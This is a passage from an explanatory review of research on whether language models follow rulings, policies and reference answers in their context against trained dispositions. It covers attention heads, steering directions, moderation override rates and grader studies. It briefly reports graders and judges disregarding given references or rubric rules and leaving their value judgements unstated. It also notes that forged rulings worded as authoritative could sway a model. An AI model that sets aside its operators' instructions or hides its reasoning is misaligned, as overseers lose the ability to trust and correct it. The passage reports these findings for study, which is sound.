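Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately and seems to add much of what the model learned in training about the words there. The model picks the next token from the vector at the last position, so to continue "The capital of Poland is", it needs information about Poland there. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces two heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that carry the country's name to that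 position. One of them can also turn a country's vector into the names of some capitals by itself, so a head can recall some information as well as move it.

Each part adds its output to the vector. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write this as

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what the attention heads add and m_ℓ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^s.

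Because the final vector is a sum, each score is roughly a sum too. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital. The contributions below are invented, and the example considers only two answers, London and Warsaw.

| Part of the model | Adds to "Warsaw" | Adds to "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Head that recalls Poland's capital | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Head that copies the city in the prompt | 0.0 | 3.0 |
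| Feed-forward layers | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.5 |

"Warsaw" has the larger total, so it is the more likely answer, with a probability of e^5 / (e^5 + e^4.5), or 62%. If the copying head added 4.0 instead of 3.0, "London" would total 5.5 and have the 62% probability instead. The totals don't show which part of a score came from the prompt and which from training.

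Strengthening the copying head by the same amount would have little effect if the model recalled "Warsaw" more strongly. If the recalling head added 6.0, "Warsaw" would total 8.0, and "London" would have a probability of about 8% even with the stronger copying head. If decisions work the same way, precedent in the context should sway the model more in borderline cases than in cases where it has a strong trained disposition.

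### Turning heads up and down

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the attention heads responsible for each answer. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. For each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads, they subtracted what it added to the stated city's score from what it added to the remembered city's score.

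One head strongly favoured the remembered city. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers giving the city in the prompt from 26% to 86.2%, and cut the share giving the remembered city from 43% to 4%. Increasing the share of remembered answers was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised it only from 43% to 50%.

The head was specific to geography. The tokens it promoted most were largely place names and related words. When the researchers applied the same change to facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, the model gave both the remembered answer and the one stated in the context less often. They had found where one small model kept some of its knowledge of places, not a general switch between memory and context.

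Jin and colleagues disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models, to see when each part mattered. They found that early feed-forward layers added information about the words in the prompt, middle layers moved information about the question to the last position, and attention heads in later layers retrieved the answer. They called these late heads "memory heads" if they recalled an answer learned in training and "context heads" if they copied one from the prompt.

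To measure a head's importance, the researchers ran the model on the normal prompt and again with the stated city blanked out. They then repeated the normal run, replacing that head's output with its output from the blanked run and keeping every other head's output frozen. They took the change in the gap between the remembered and stated answers as the head's contribution. Across eight models, deleting the heads that worked against memory raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Deleting the heads that worked against the context raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

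Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one with the true capital and one with a false capital. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. When they blocked the flow of information from different words, they found that the model was copying the capital from the sentence that agreed with its memory, and no longer recalling it from the country's name. If a search returns two conflicting rulings, a model may likewise copy its result from the one that agrees with its trained disposition.

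### Heads that switch roles

These early studies used small models and mostly one-sentence conflicts, and later work has revised their findings. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a bare false sentence with a fluent passage supporting the same claim. They worked with Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and identified the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a bare sentence. They then removed the same heads when the model read a passage.

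| Head removed | Change in probability of the stated answer, bare sentence | Same, fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect when the false claim came with supporting text. A head's role therefore depends on the input it receives from earlier layers. The term "memory head" describes only what a head does on one kind of prompt.

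Combining too many changes could also weaken their effect, even when each worked on its own. With fluent passages, the model gave its remembered answer a probability of 0.03. The best single change raised this to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head alters what later heads receive, which may change how they behave.

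Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer model that learns two tasks. One is to recall the fact that goes with a subject, and the other is to repeat the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training puts both abilities into the same head. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

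and the copied answer otherwise. C₁ and C₂ are how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ are how strongly it turns each of these into an output. This model is far simpler than a real one, but it supports the picture in the Warsaw example, since the stronger pathway wins and no separate part judges between them.

They also found a more reliable way to intervene, using heads that helped on every kind of prompt. They recorded these heads' outputs in a first run and added scaled copies of them in a second. On fluent passages, this raised Gemma-2b's correct remembered answers from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of fact, compared with 42.4% for Jin's method and 10.5% for a written instruction to rely on memory. But methods that do well on artificial conflicts may not do as well on real documents. Augenstein reports that no technique was clearly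 the best when her group compared techniques ranging from prompting to internal interventions, partly on real search results.

The finding that the conflict between memory and context is settled in the later layers has held up better than the idea of fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the vector after each layer into token scores, as if the model had stopped there. In all the model families they tested, the scores for the remembered answer and the answer stated in the context separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

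### One direction that sets reliance on context

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for where a model represents whether to answer from context or memory, rather than for the heads that carry each answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts that contained the same false statement and the same question. One prompt in each pair included an instruction to use only the context, and the other an instruction to ignore it. The trained model answered both prompts correctly in about 95% of pairs.

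They then learned a single direction in the vector after layer 16. A direction here is a vector u of length 1, and the amount of u in the model's vector h is one number, u·h. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set that number by hand:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

The model tended to answer from the context when c was set to 6 and from memory when c was set to −6. It got both answers in a pair right 83% of the time, although this one number in one layer was its only indication of which source to use. The same direction also worked in the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the task and got both answers right 73% of the time. The researchers found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

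Their results suggest that layers 12 to 16 process the instruction, and later layers, especially layer 24, then retrieve the matching answer. Versions of the model that separated the two instructions more widely along this direction also did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908. This may explain how an instruction to answer only from a document can have such a large effect.

But the direction represents reliance on the context in general, so turning it up could increase the influence of irrelevant and overruled rulings along with the right one. Steering also worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context, but a ruling usually changes only a step towards the answer. Minder and colleagues found that models were generally better at using a statement that gave the final answer, such as "(5+1)/2 = 7", than one that changed only a step, such as "5+1 = 8".

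### Whether anything inside ranks sources

For precedent to work as it does in court, a model would need to weigh texts by their authority. Two studies from September 2026 looked for internal signals of a text's authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. Models followed the note least when its wording was hedged and most when it cited a "verified source".

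The researchers then found one direction associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user who claimed to be an expert. In three families of open models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11. The difference is surprising because the two directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. The separation was less clean in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. In Gemma-4, which also followed the notes, no direction they tested reliably controlled the behaviour.

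Removing the source direction also reduced agreement when the note appeared in a system message or a block of retrieved documents, which is closer to how a ruling would reach a model. The effect was weaker there, a drop of about 20 to 31 points.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether such a signal affects a model's choice without steering. They varied only the presentation of a false claim, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident versions 90% of the time and the rumours 14%. The researchers identified a direction for authority at each of eight layers, then swapped the model's activations along those directions between matching prompts. The swap reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps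 along random directions had almost no effect.

The directions carried over poorly to other subjects. On questions about objects' materials, directions learned from colour questions closed 9% of the gap between high and low authority, compared with 57% for directions learned from materials questions. On questions about countries and US states, a direction learned on one distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on the other, but swapping along it in any single layer changed the answers by less than 4 percentage points.

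Shih and colleagues also found that adding redundant sentences to the prompt reduced the effect of authority on the answers from 45 points to 12 for countries and from 49 to about 7 for states. The difference in authority was still just as easy to read from the model's vectors, so a model can represent a source as authoritative without giving it much more weight.

Research on conflicting instructions has found a similar gap. Developers usually intend the system prompt, which an operator writes, to outrank the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting constraints. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, although its vectors contained a readable signal about how it would resolve them. Steering with that signal raised compliance from 13% to 53%. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that models registered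 conflicts between system and user instructions more strongly than conflicts involving social cues such as expertise or consensus, but resolved only the social ones consistently. If this holds for rulings, official rank may matter less than how expert a ruling sounds.

The newest research shows that language models represent how authoritative a source sounds, and that this representation partly causes their answers. It is only one of several influences, and the size of its effect depends on the model, the subject and the wording. Nobody has found a component that ranks sources by authority, as the rules of precedent rank an appeal court above a trial court. Marking a ruling as binding should therefore give it more weight, but a strong enough trained disposition could still outweigh it. Because the representation responds to words such as "verified", a forged or overruled ruling with the same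 wording could trigger it too.

### From one-word answers to judgements

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers of a word or two, but applying a ruling takes several steps of judgement. If the flu ruling had to prevail at four steps to decide the bronchitis request, and had an independent 90% chance at each, it would decide the request only about 66% of the time. The steps aren't independent, though, because each sentence the model writes becomes context for the next. An early remark that illness is a good excuse could make a waiver more likely, and an early statement of the reporting rule could make it less likely.

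Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, examined models' internals during longer responses, where a stated priority could conflict with the model's own tendencies. They wrote requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants to remove a wasp nest without professional help, so helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. They used a clause in the system prompt to give one value priority, and tried each request with each value prioritized in turn. Another model scored how well each response preserved each value.

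From the tested model's internal vectors, they calculated a number P for each value, and predicted the winner from the difference:

m_ij = P_i − P_j

A positive margin predicts that value i will prevail over value j. The researchers fitted these numbers to the model's behaviour, so they don't show that the model itself does this subtraction. But they also predicted conflicts between pairs of values that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Accuracy on these pairs averaged 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. This is the chance of ranking a random response that broke the clause above a random one that kept it, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions were most accurate when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and less accurate when both were protective, such as honesty and privacy.

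Che and Wu also fitted a separate predictor to each of three pairs of values. These predictors used only the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that read the prompt's text. Whether the clause would win was therefore partly predictable before the model gave any reasons. If rulings work the same way, the model may often be leaning towards a result before it writes its discussion of precedent.

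A predictor given only which value the clause favoured scored about 0.69 to 0.72, so models must have broken the clauses considerably more often in one direction than in the other, as expected if the clauses were competing with a trained disposition. The internal signal also had some control over the result. In Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the model's vectors one way and then the other along the predicted directions moved the outcome by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

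Che and Wu's clauses stated which value should win, whereas a model applying a ruling to a new case has to work out what the ruling requires. The models they tested were also small, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, and did not reason at length before answering. A model that does might still change its answer while reasoning.

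## Why a trained disposition is not the same as a learned fact

A model that reads a single false sentence about a film will usually repeat it, but it may not follow a single ruling as readily. Both documents disagree with the model's training, but following a ruling requires the model to change how it behaves, not just which fact it states.

Suppose the electricity company's model assumes that a bill was due on 1 May, and a document gives the date as 3 May. The document is evidence, and once the model accepts it, nothing stops the model from using the new date. Now suppose the model reads the ruling that refused a waiver to the customer with flu. It can accept that the company refused the waiver and had its reasons, and still waive the fee for the customer with bronchitis, without making any mistake about the record.

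In legal terms, a factual document needs only theoretical authority, which gives a reader reason to believe what it says, while a binding ruling has practical authority, which requires a reader to follow it even if it seems wrong. A model that treated every text as evidence would follow a ruling only as far as the ruling seemed right. It could discount a harsh ruling as a probable error, much as GPT-4o discounted a document that gave an implausible drug dose.

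The two kinds of conflict can overlap. "This company doesn't excuse illnesses reported late" is a fact about the company, and a model with no inclination either way could learn it like any other fact. The difference matters when the model accepts every fact in the record and would still decide differently.

### Reasons to expect rulings to work like facts

A model computes a probability for "Refuse" the same way it computes one for "Warsaw", so if context can shift one, it should be able to shift the other.

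Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights a series of yes-or-no questions with answers in the character of, for example, a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then checked whether the model answered the next question in character. The models were initially unlikely to do so, because developers' later training suppresses such answers. A few examples made little difference, but somewhere before 128 examples the models switched quite suddenly to answering in character.

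The formula treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer in character (c) or not (c′), given the examples x:

log [ P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) ] = log [ P(c) / P(c′) ] + log [ P(x | c) / P(x | c′) ]

The first term on the right is the trained inclination, and the second is what the examples add. Each further example adds less than the one before. To apply this to rulings, suppose that N rulings together add √N. This formula and the inclinations below are invented.

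| Rulings in the context | Chance of following them, fairly strong contrary inclination (−4) | Same, very strong contrary inclination (−8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 2% |
| 36 | 88% | 12% |

On this view, a disposition is just a learned fact that takes more evidence to change. Three or four retrieved rulings might seem to have no effect, but a few dozen on the same point could reverse the model's decision. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that read images, where 16 examples were enough to overcome a strong expectation about what an image would show.

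However, Bigelow and colleagues presented the persona examples as the model's own earlier replies in a conversation, while a retrieved ruling is somebody else's decision. This difference probably matters, because the model may have been staying consistent with itself.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this conflict since 2022. They show a model a few texts with labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and ask it to label another. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy. The models seemed to learn the format and the available labels from the examples and rely on their training for the rest.

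Random labels contain no rule to learn, so *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels consistently, marking good reviews as negative and bad ones as positive. Small models mostly kept using the labels in the ordinary way, while the largest models of the time could learn the reversal. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers the theoretical explanation that small models concentrate on the most important features of a text, while larger models also cover minor features and are therefore more easily influenced by labels in the context, including wrong ones.

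*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the experiment on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Its main result, an override rate of exactly zero, follows from its definition: an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible. The rate at which the models gave the reversed label is more useful. With no examples, Llama-3.1-8B labelled over 90% of reviews correctly in two collections. After eight reversed examples, it gave the reversed label for 52% of reviews in one collection and 53% in the other.

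So the examples had a large effect, but the model didn't learn the new rule from them. A model that gives each of the two labels about half the time is no more accurate than chance under either rule. The model was still instructed to give the sentiment of each review and wasn't told that the labels were reversed, so it had some reason to treat the examples as mistakes.

Other work suggests that small models can do better. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned some reversed labelling tasks from examples, including models with just over a billion weights. How closely a model follows examples also depends on its training. In Google Research's *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, models followed reversed labels much more often after being trained on examples with arbitrary labels instead of meaningful ones.

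These experiments test something between a fact and a disposition. To write "negative" beside a good review, a model has to stop using the label in its usual sense, but it doesn't have to treat the review as bad. Refusing a waiver to a sick customer is different because it changes what happens to her.

### Reasons to expect more resistance

Developers deliberately train models to keep some dispositions under pressure, such as refusing to help with poisons however a user words the request. Presumably no developer trains a model to insist on the answer "Warsaw" whatever a document says. A retrieved ruling that permits a dangerous answer looks a lot like an attempt to persuade the model to abandon its training. Developers want some resistance to such rulings, because a model that followed every one would be easy to manipulate.

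Many other dispositions are probably by-products of training. A developer is unlikely to have deliberately trained a model to excuse late payers with bronchitis, for example. If deliberate training is the main source of resistance, a company should find it easy to make its model stricter about late fees and hard to make it more permissive about anything safety training covers. The best direct test of trained dispositions compares stricter and more permissive policies, and its results don't fit this expectation well.

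### Moderation policies that contradict the model

Many platforms now put their moderation policy in the model's prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this is not stable enough to rely on alone. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often a model follows such a policy when it would otherwise have decided differently.

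The researchers, at eBay, first recorded each model's unaided decisions by asking it to act as a content moderator and answer only "remove" or "allow", with no policy to apply. They then wrote two policies for each kind of content. For health claims, the permissive policy called for removing only claims that contradict established science, and the restrictive one called for removing anything without clear mainstream support. For hate speech, the permissive policy called for removing only posts that explicitly dehumanise people, and the restrictive one called for removing anything offensive, whatever its intent.

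A case counted as a conflict under the permissive policy if the model had removed the item unaided, and under the restrictive policy if it had allowed it. For a set D of such cases,

override rate = (cases in D where the model changed its decision) / |D|

and the researchers call the remainder "alignment inertia". They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. They chose models with public weights because a commercial provider may add hidden instructions of its own, which would make it unclear whether the weights or those instructions caused the resistance.

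Override rates ranged from 10.2% to 80.0%. Llama changed 69.4% of its decisions on health claims when the policy became more permissive, but only 10.2% when it became more restrictive. When the models kept their original decisions, they assigned those decisions an average probability of 41.1% to 94.7%, depending on the condition. Many of the retained decisions were therefore firm, though Mistral's under the permissive health policy were not.

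These rates understate how well the models followed the policies, because the formula counts every unchanged decision as a failure, even when the new policy calls for the same decision. Of the 373 posts that Llama removed unaided, 146 are labeled "hate speech" in the original dataset. Under the researchers' own scheme, a model following the permissive policy should remove those too. Llama still removed 112 of them, and the formula counts all 112 as failures.

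The paper also reports override rates for each class of content, which let us estimate the results without those cases. The last column below covers only items for which the policy required a different decision.

| Model and content | Policy | Override rate as reported | Override rate where the policy required a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | Permissive | 69.4% | 80% |
| Llama, health claims | Restrictive | 10.2% | 17% |
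| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 50.9% | 69% |
| Llama, hate speech | Restrictive | 48.0% | 86% (28 posts) |
| Mistral, health claims | Permissive | 80.0% | 90% |
| Mistral, health claims | Restrictive | 67.4% | 74% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73.4% | 84% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Restrictive | 58.1% | 93% (14 posts) |

The recalculation changes the overall result, though it relies on the dataset's labels, which won't always match the wording of the policies. In seven of the eight conditions, models, even small ones, followed the policy in the prompt in roughly 70 to 90% of real conflicts.

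Llama's reluctance to remove health claims remains, with two possible explanations. The model may have a disposition to leave such claims up, or it may have followed the restrictive policy but wrongly classified many of the claims as having mainstream support. Asking it separately whether each claim had such support would help distinguish the two.

The researchers also call the unaided decisions a noisy estimate of each model's tendency, so some apparent overrides may be borderline cases.

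### What fine-tuning changed

Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples labelled according to each policy. They used LoRA, which uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They aimed for 1,500 examples per policy, but ran out of suitable health claims in three conditions and used 515 to 527 examples in those three.

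| Model and content | Policy | Policy in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | Permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama, health claims | Restrictive | 10.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama, hate speech | Restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral, health claims | Permissive | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral, health claims | Restrictive | 67.4% | 49.5% |
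| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Restrictive | 58.1% | 11.6% |

The reported override rate fell in six of eight conditions, but for hate speech much of the drop comes from the same flaw in the formula. A real drop would worry anyone hoping to train rulings into a model, because it would mean that training on a policy made the model less likely to follow it.

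Under the restrictive hate speech policy, Llama's 127 conflict cases include 99 posts that the dataset labels as neither hateful nor offensive, so the policy should allow them. With the policy in its prompt, Llama wrongly started removing 37 of these posts. After fine-tuning, it removed 5. Of the 28 posts that it should have started removing, it removed 24 before fine-tuning and 22 after. Judged by the labels, it got 86 of the 127 posts right before fine-tuning and 116 after, while its override rate fell by more than half.

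Something similar probably happened under the permissive hate speech policy. A model that followed the labels perfectly would have an override rate of about 61% on Llama's conflict cases and 64% on Mistral's, which is almost exactly what the fine-tuned models scored. These figures are therefore poor evidence of resistance, although matching totals don't prove that the models changed their answers on the right posts.

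The drops under the permissive health policy may be real, but the researchers warn that the small training set for that policy consisted mostly of claims to remove, so a model trained on it would learn to remove claims.

The researchers then used TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training example influenced an output, to find out why some decisions didn't change. In six of eight conditions, the estimated influence of the fine-tuning examples separated changed from retained decisions well, with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The retained decisions were those that the fine-tuning examples had influenced less. Since many of those decisions were correct, this doesn't show that the old training conflicted with the new.

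The main lesson for case records is that a tester has to establish what the ruling requires in each case before counting conflicts, and can't assume that every decision of one kind should change.

### When the definition changes the explanation more than the decision

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examines moderation decisions that depend even more on judgement. The study used 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed to express pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers asked a range of models, including GPT-4o, to make the same judgement, with and without definitions of the two categories.

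The definitions changed roughly 5 to 25% of the labels, depending on the model and the slur. They moved GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 closer to the community's judgement and Llama 3 further from it. Google's moderation model ShieldGemma improved because a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation made it less likely to flag any text. It flagged fewer reclaimed uses but also became more likely to miss real abuse.

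The models' explanations changed more than their labels did. The models used the definitions' wording whichever label they chose, and words from the definition of reclaimed use became common even in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A ruling could likewise affect the wording of an explanation while doing little to change the decision.

### Grading by an answer the model disbelieves

A model that grades exam answers is much like a judge bound by precedent. It only has to mark each answer right or wrong according to the answer key, even if it doesn't believe the key.

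Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers against reference answers, but replaced the correct references with wrong ones. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might be someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, it was a believable mistake, such as a different goalkeeper. Each model graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't.

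On science questions with random swaps, accuracy changed as follows:

| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A model that graded by its own knowledge instead of the swapped reference would score 0%, and one that marked every answer wrong would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the most severe errors came when the answer matched the swapped reference, so a score near 50% mostly reflects graders marking answers wrong even when they are identical to that reference.

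The graders could do the task itself. When the researchers used a model's own wrong answer to a question as the reference, the model graded almost as accurately as with the original reference. The graders had trouble when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training, and more so for stable facts than for fast-changing ones.

Prompting helped only partly. On the science questions, a more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss under random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss under plausible swaps but increased the loss under random swaps to 66.2 points. When the reference looked absurd, reasoning seems to have given the model more opportunity to use facts learned in training.

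These results are a strong argument against assuming that models that defer to documents will also defer to rulings. In the experiments on facts, models readily repeated a single false sentence. Here, several capable models failed to apply a false statement as a standard, a slightly different task that required little more than comparing two names. The studies used different models and materials, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

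A model can ignore standards of quality in the same way. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the researchers took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion without changing the conversation or the response. The grader should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been imperfect because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, but the researchers checked them by hand, so there were probably not enough errors to explain such low figures.

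### Twenty decisions without reasons

When a record contains only facts and outcomes, a model must infer the reasons for the decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this for moral decisions.

The researchers used an earlier study in which 132 people had each decided 40 cases. In every case, two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants needed the only available kidney. For each person, the researchers gave a model 20 of the decisions and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also used the same 20 decisions to train two simple programs, a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions.

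| Predictor | No examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Four of the eight language models did better with the examples and four did worse, and no model gained more than about 6 percentage points. The simple programs show that the examples contained enough information to do much better.

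The models' own fixed priorities may be part of the explanation. In another of the paper's experiments, the two DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, while people weighed age, drinking and health against each other. But we can't tell from low accuracy alone whether the models' priorities overrode the examples or the models failed to detect the pattern in them. If trained priorities were the cause, the wrong predictions should mostly match the model's own choices, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

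Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each person and tested them on the remaining 10. Qwen-3-14B improved from 58.0% to 76.7%, about as good as simple programs trained on the same data. The fine-tuned models learned the group's choices rather than one person's, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model can learn a lot from being fine-tuned on bare outcomes, even if it learns very little from seeing them in its context.

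Precedent is in some respects an easier problem than the kidney cases, because a retrieved ruling should closely resemble the new case and a good ruling gives reasons. The kidney cases had random attributes. The result is mainly a reason for caution about records that list only who won.

### How much context moves moral judgements

Dispositions do respond to context. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then changed one feature. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the decision-maker's family. The effect of a variation v on a scenario x is the change in the probability of the rule-breaking action a\*:

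shift = p(a\* | v(x)) − p(a\* | x)

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Initially stricter models shifted about as much as lenient ones. People shifted too, but they responded most to the family version, while most models responded more to an explicit benefit.

That shift is small, and it could also work against a ruling. If the customer with bronchitis describes her illness vividly, she may strengthen the model's inclination to waive the fee, even though the ruling makes the severity of the illness irrelevant.

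*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' values on abstract questions with their choices in concrete conflicts and found different priorities. In the concrete conflicts, abstract, society-wide values generally counted for less, and personal ties and established practices counted for more. For testing a model's disposition, asking whether it believes in strict deadlines is therefore a poor substitute for having it decide specific cases of late payment.

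### Whether larger models are different

The most direct measurements of override come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Tests on larger models are less direct but fairly encouraging.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 instructions that contradict habits from training, such as writing code without comments, giving deliberately wrong answers, or giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English version, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 73.7. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights scored 30.4, and its reasoning version scored 49.2. In Lee and colleagues' study of graders, reasoning models also did better but size alone didn't help, so training a model to reason may matter more than making it bigger.

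Average scores can obscure large differences between habits. Claude 4 Opus scored 90.3 on giving deliberately wrong answers and 47.5 on unconventional formatting. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 32.6 and 71.7. An override rate measured on one disposition may not reliably predict the rate for another, even in the same model.

These are also mostly habits of style, and a model has less reason to resist a formatting instruction than a ruling it would judge unjust. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to moral rules more firmly than older ones, and that their answers to moral questions shifted less with context. If this also holds for rulings, newer models could understand a ruling better but be less likely to follow it when it conflicts with a moral rule.

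More recent models still fill gaps with values of their own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined models that use several criteria to pick the better of two responses. In one test, the instructions allowed a winner only if no criterion favoured the other response, and required the model to defer if the criteria conflicted. In all 577 picks that broke this rule and stayed the same when the responses swapped places, the model chose the response that won on more criteria, a method the instructions banned. When the instructions didn't say how to weigh conflicting criteria, GPT-6.1-sol, a 2026 model, did not state the value judgement behind its choice in 29.8% of cases with a confirmed conflict.

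Nobody seems to have repeated the moderation experiment on a current frontier model, with conflict cases defined by what the policy requires. GPT-5's near-perfect grading suggests that such a model would follow an explicit policy in most ordinary conflicts, probably more often than the 70 to 90% usual for small models. That estimate is much less certain when the model must first interpret a ruling, and even less certain when the ruling requires something its developer trained it to refuse.

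## What a past ruling's outcome and its facts each do to a new decision

A past ruling guides a model less directly than a moderation policy or an answer key does, because it gives only the facts of another case and its outcome, and the model has to work out what follows for the new case. A few experiments have shown models past rulings and measured the decisions they then made.

### Past cases compared with written rules

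In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang proposed deciding a new case in three steps:

1. A search finds the 15 past cases whose text is closest to the new one.
2. A person or a model marks each of them as a precedent for the new case or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the marked precedents becomes the new decision. The closest case settles a tie, and it also decides if nothing was marked.

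They tested this on two tasks. The first was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, with the moderators' actual decisions as the right answers. The second was to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as one of two groups of people would. Both groups had often seen toxic posts, and the people in one group had also been targets. For comparison, other participants and the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, decided from written rules. These were the communities' guidelines for the first task and a list based on the instructions for toxicity raters for the second.

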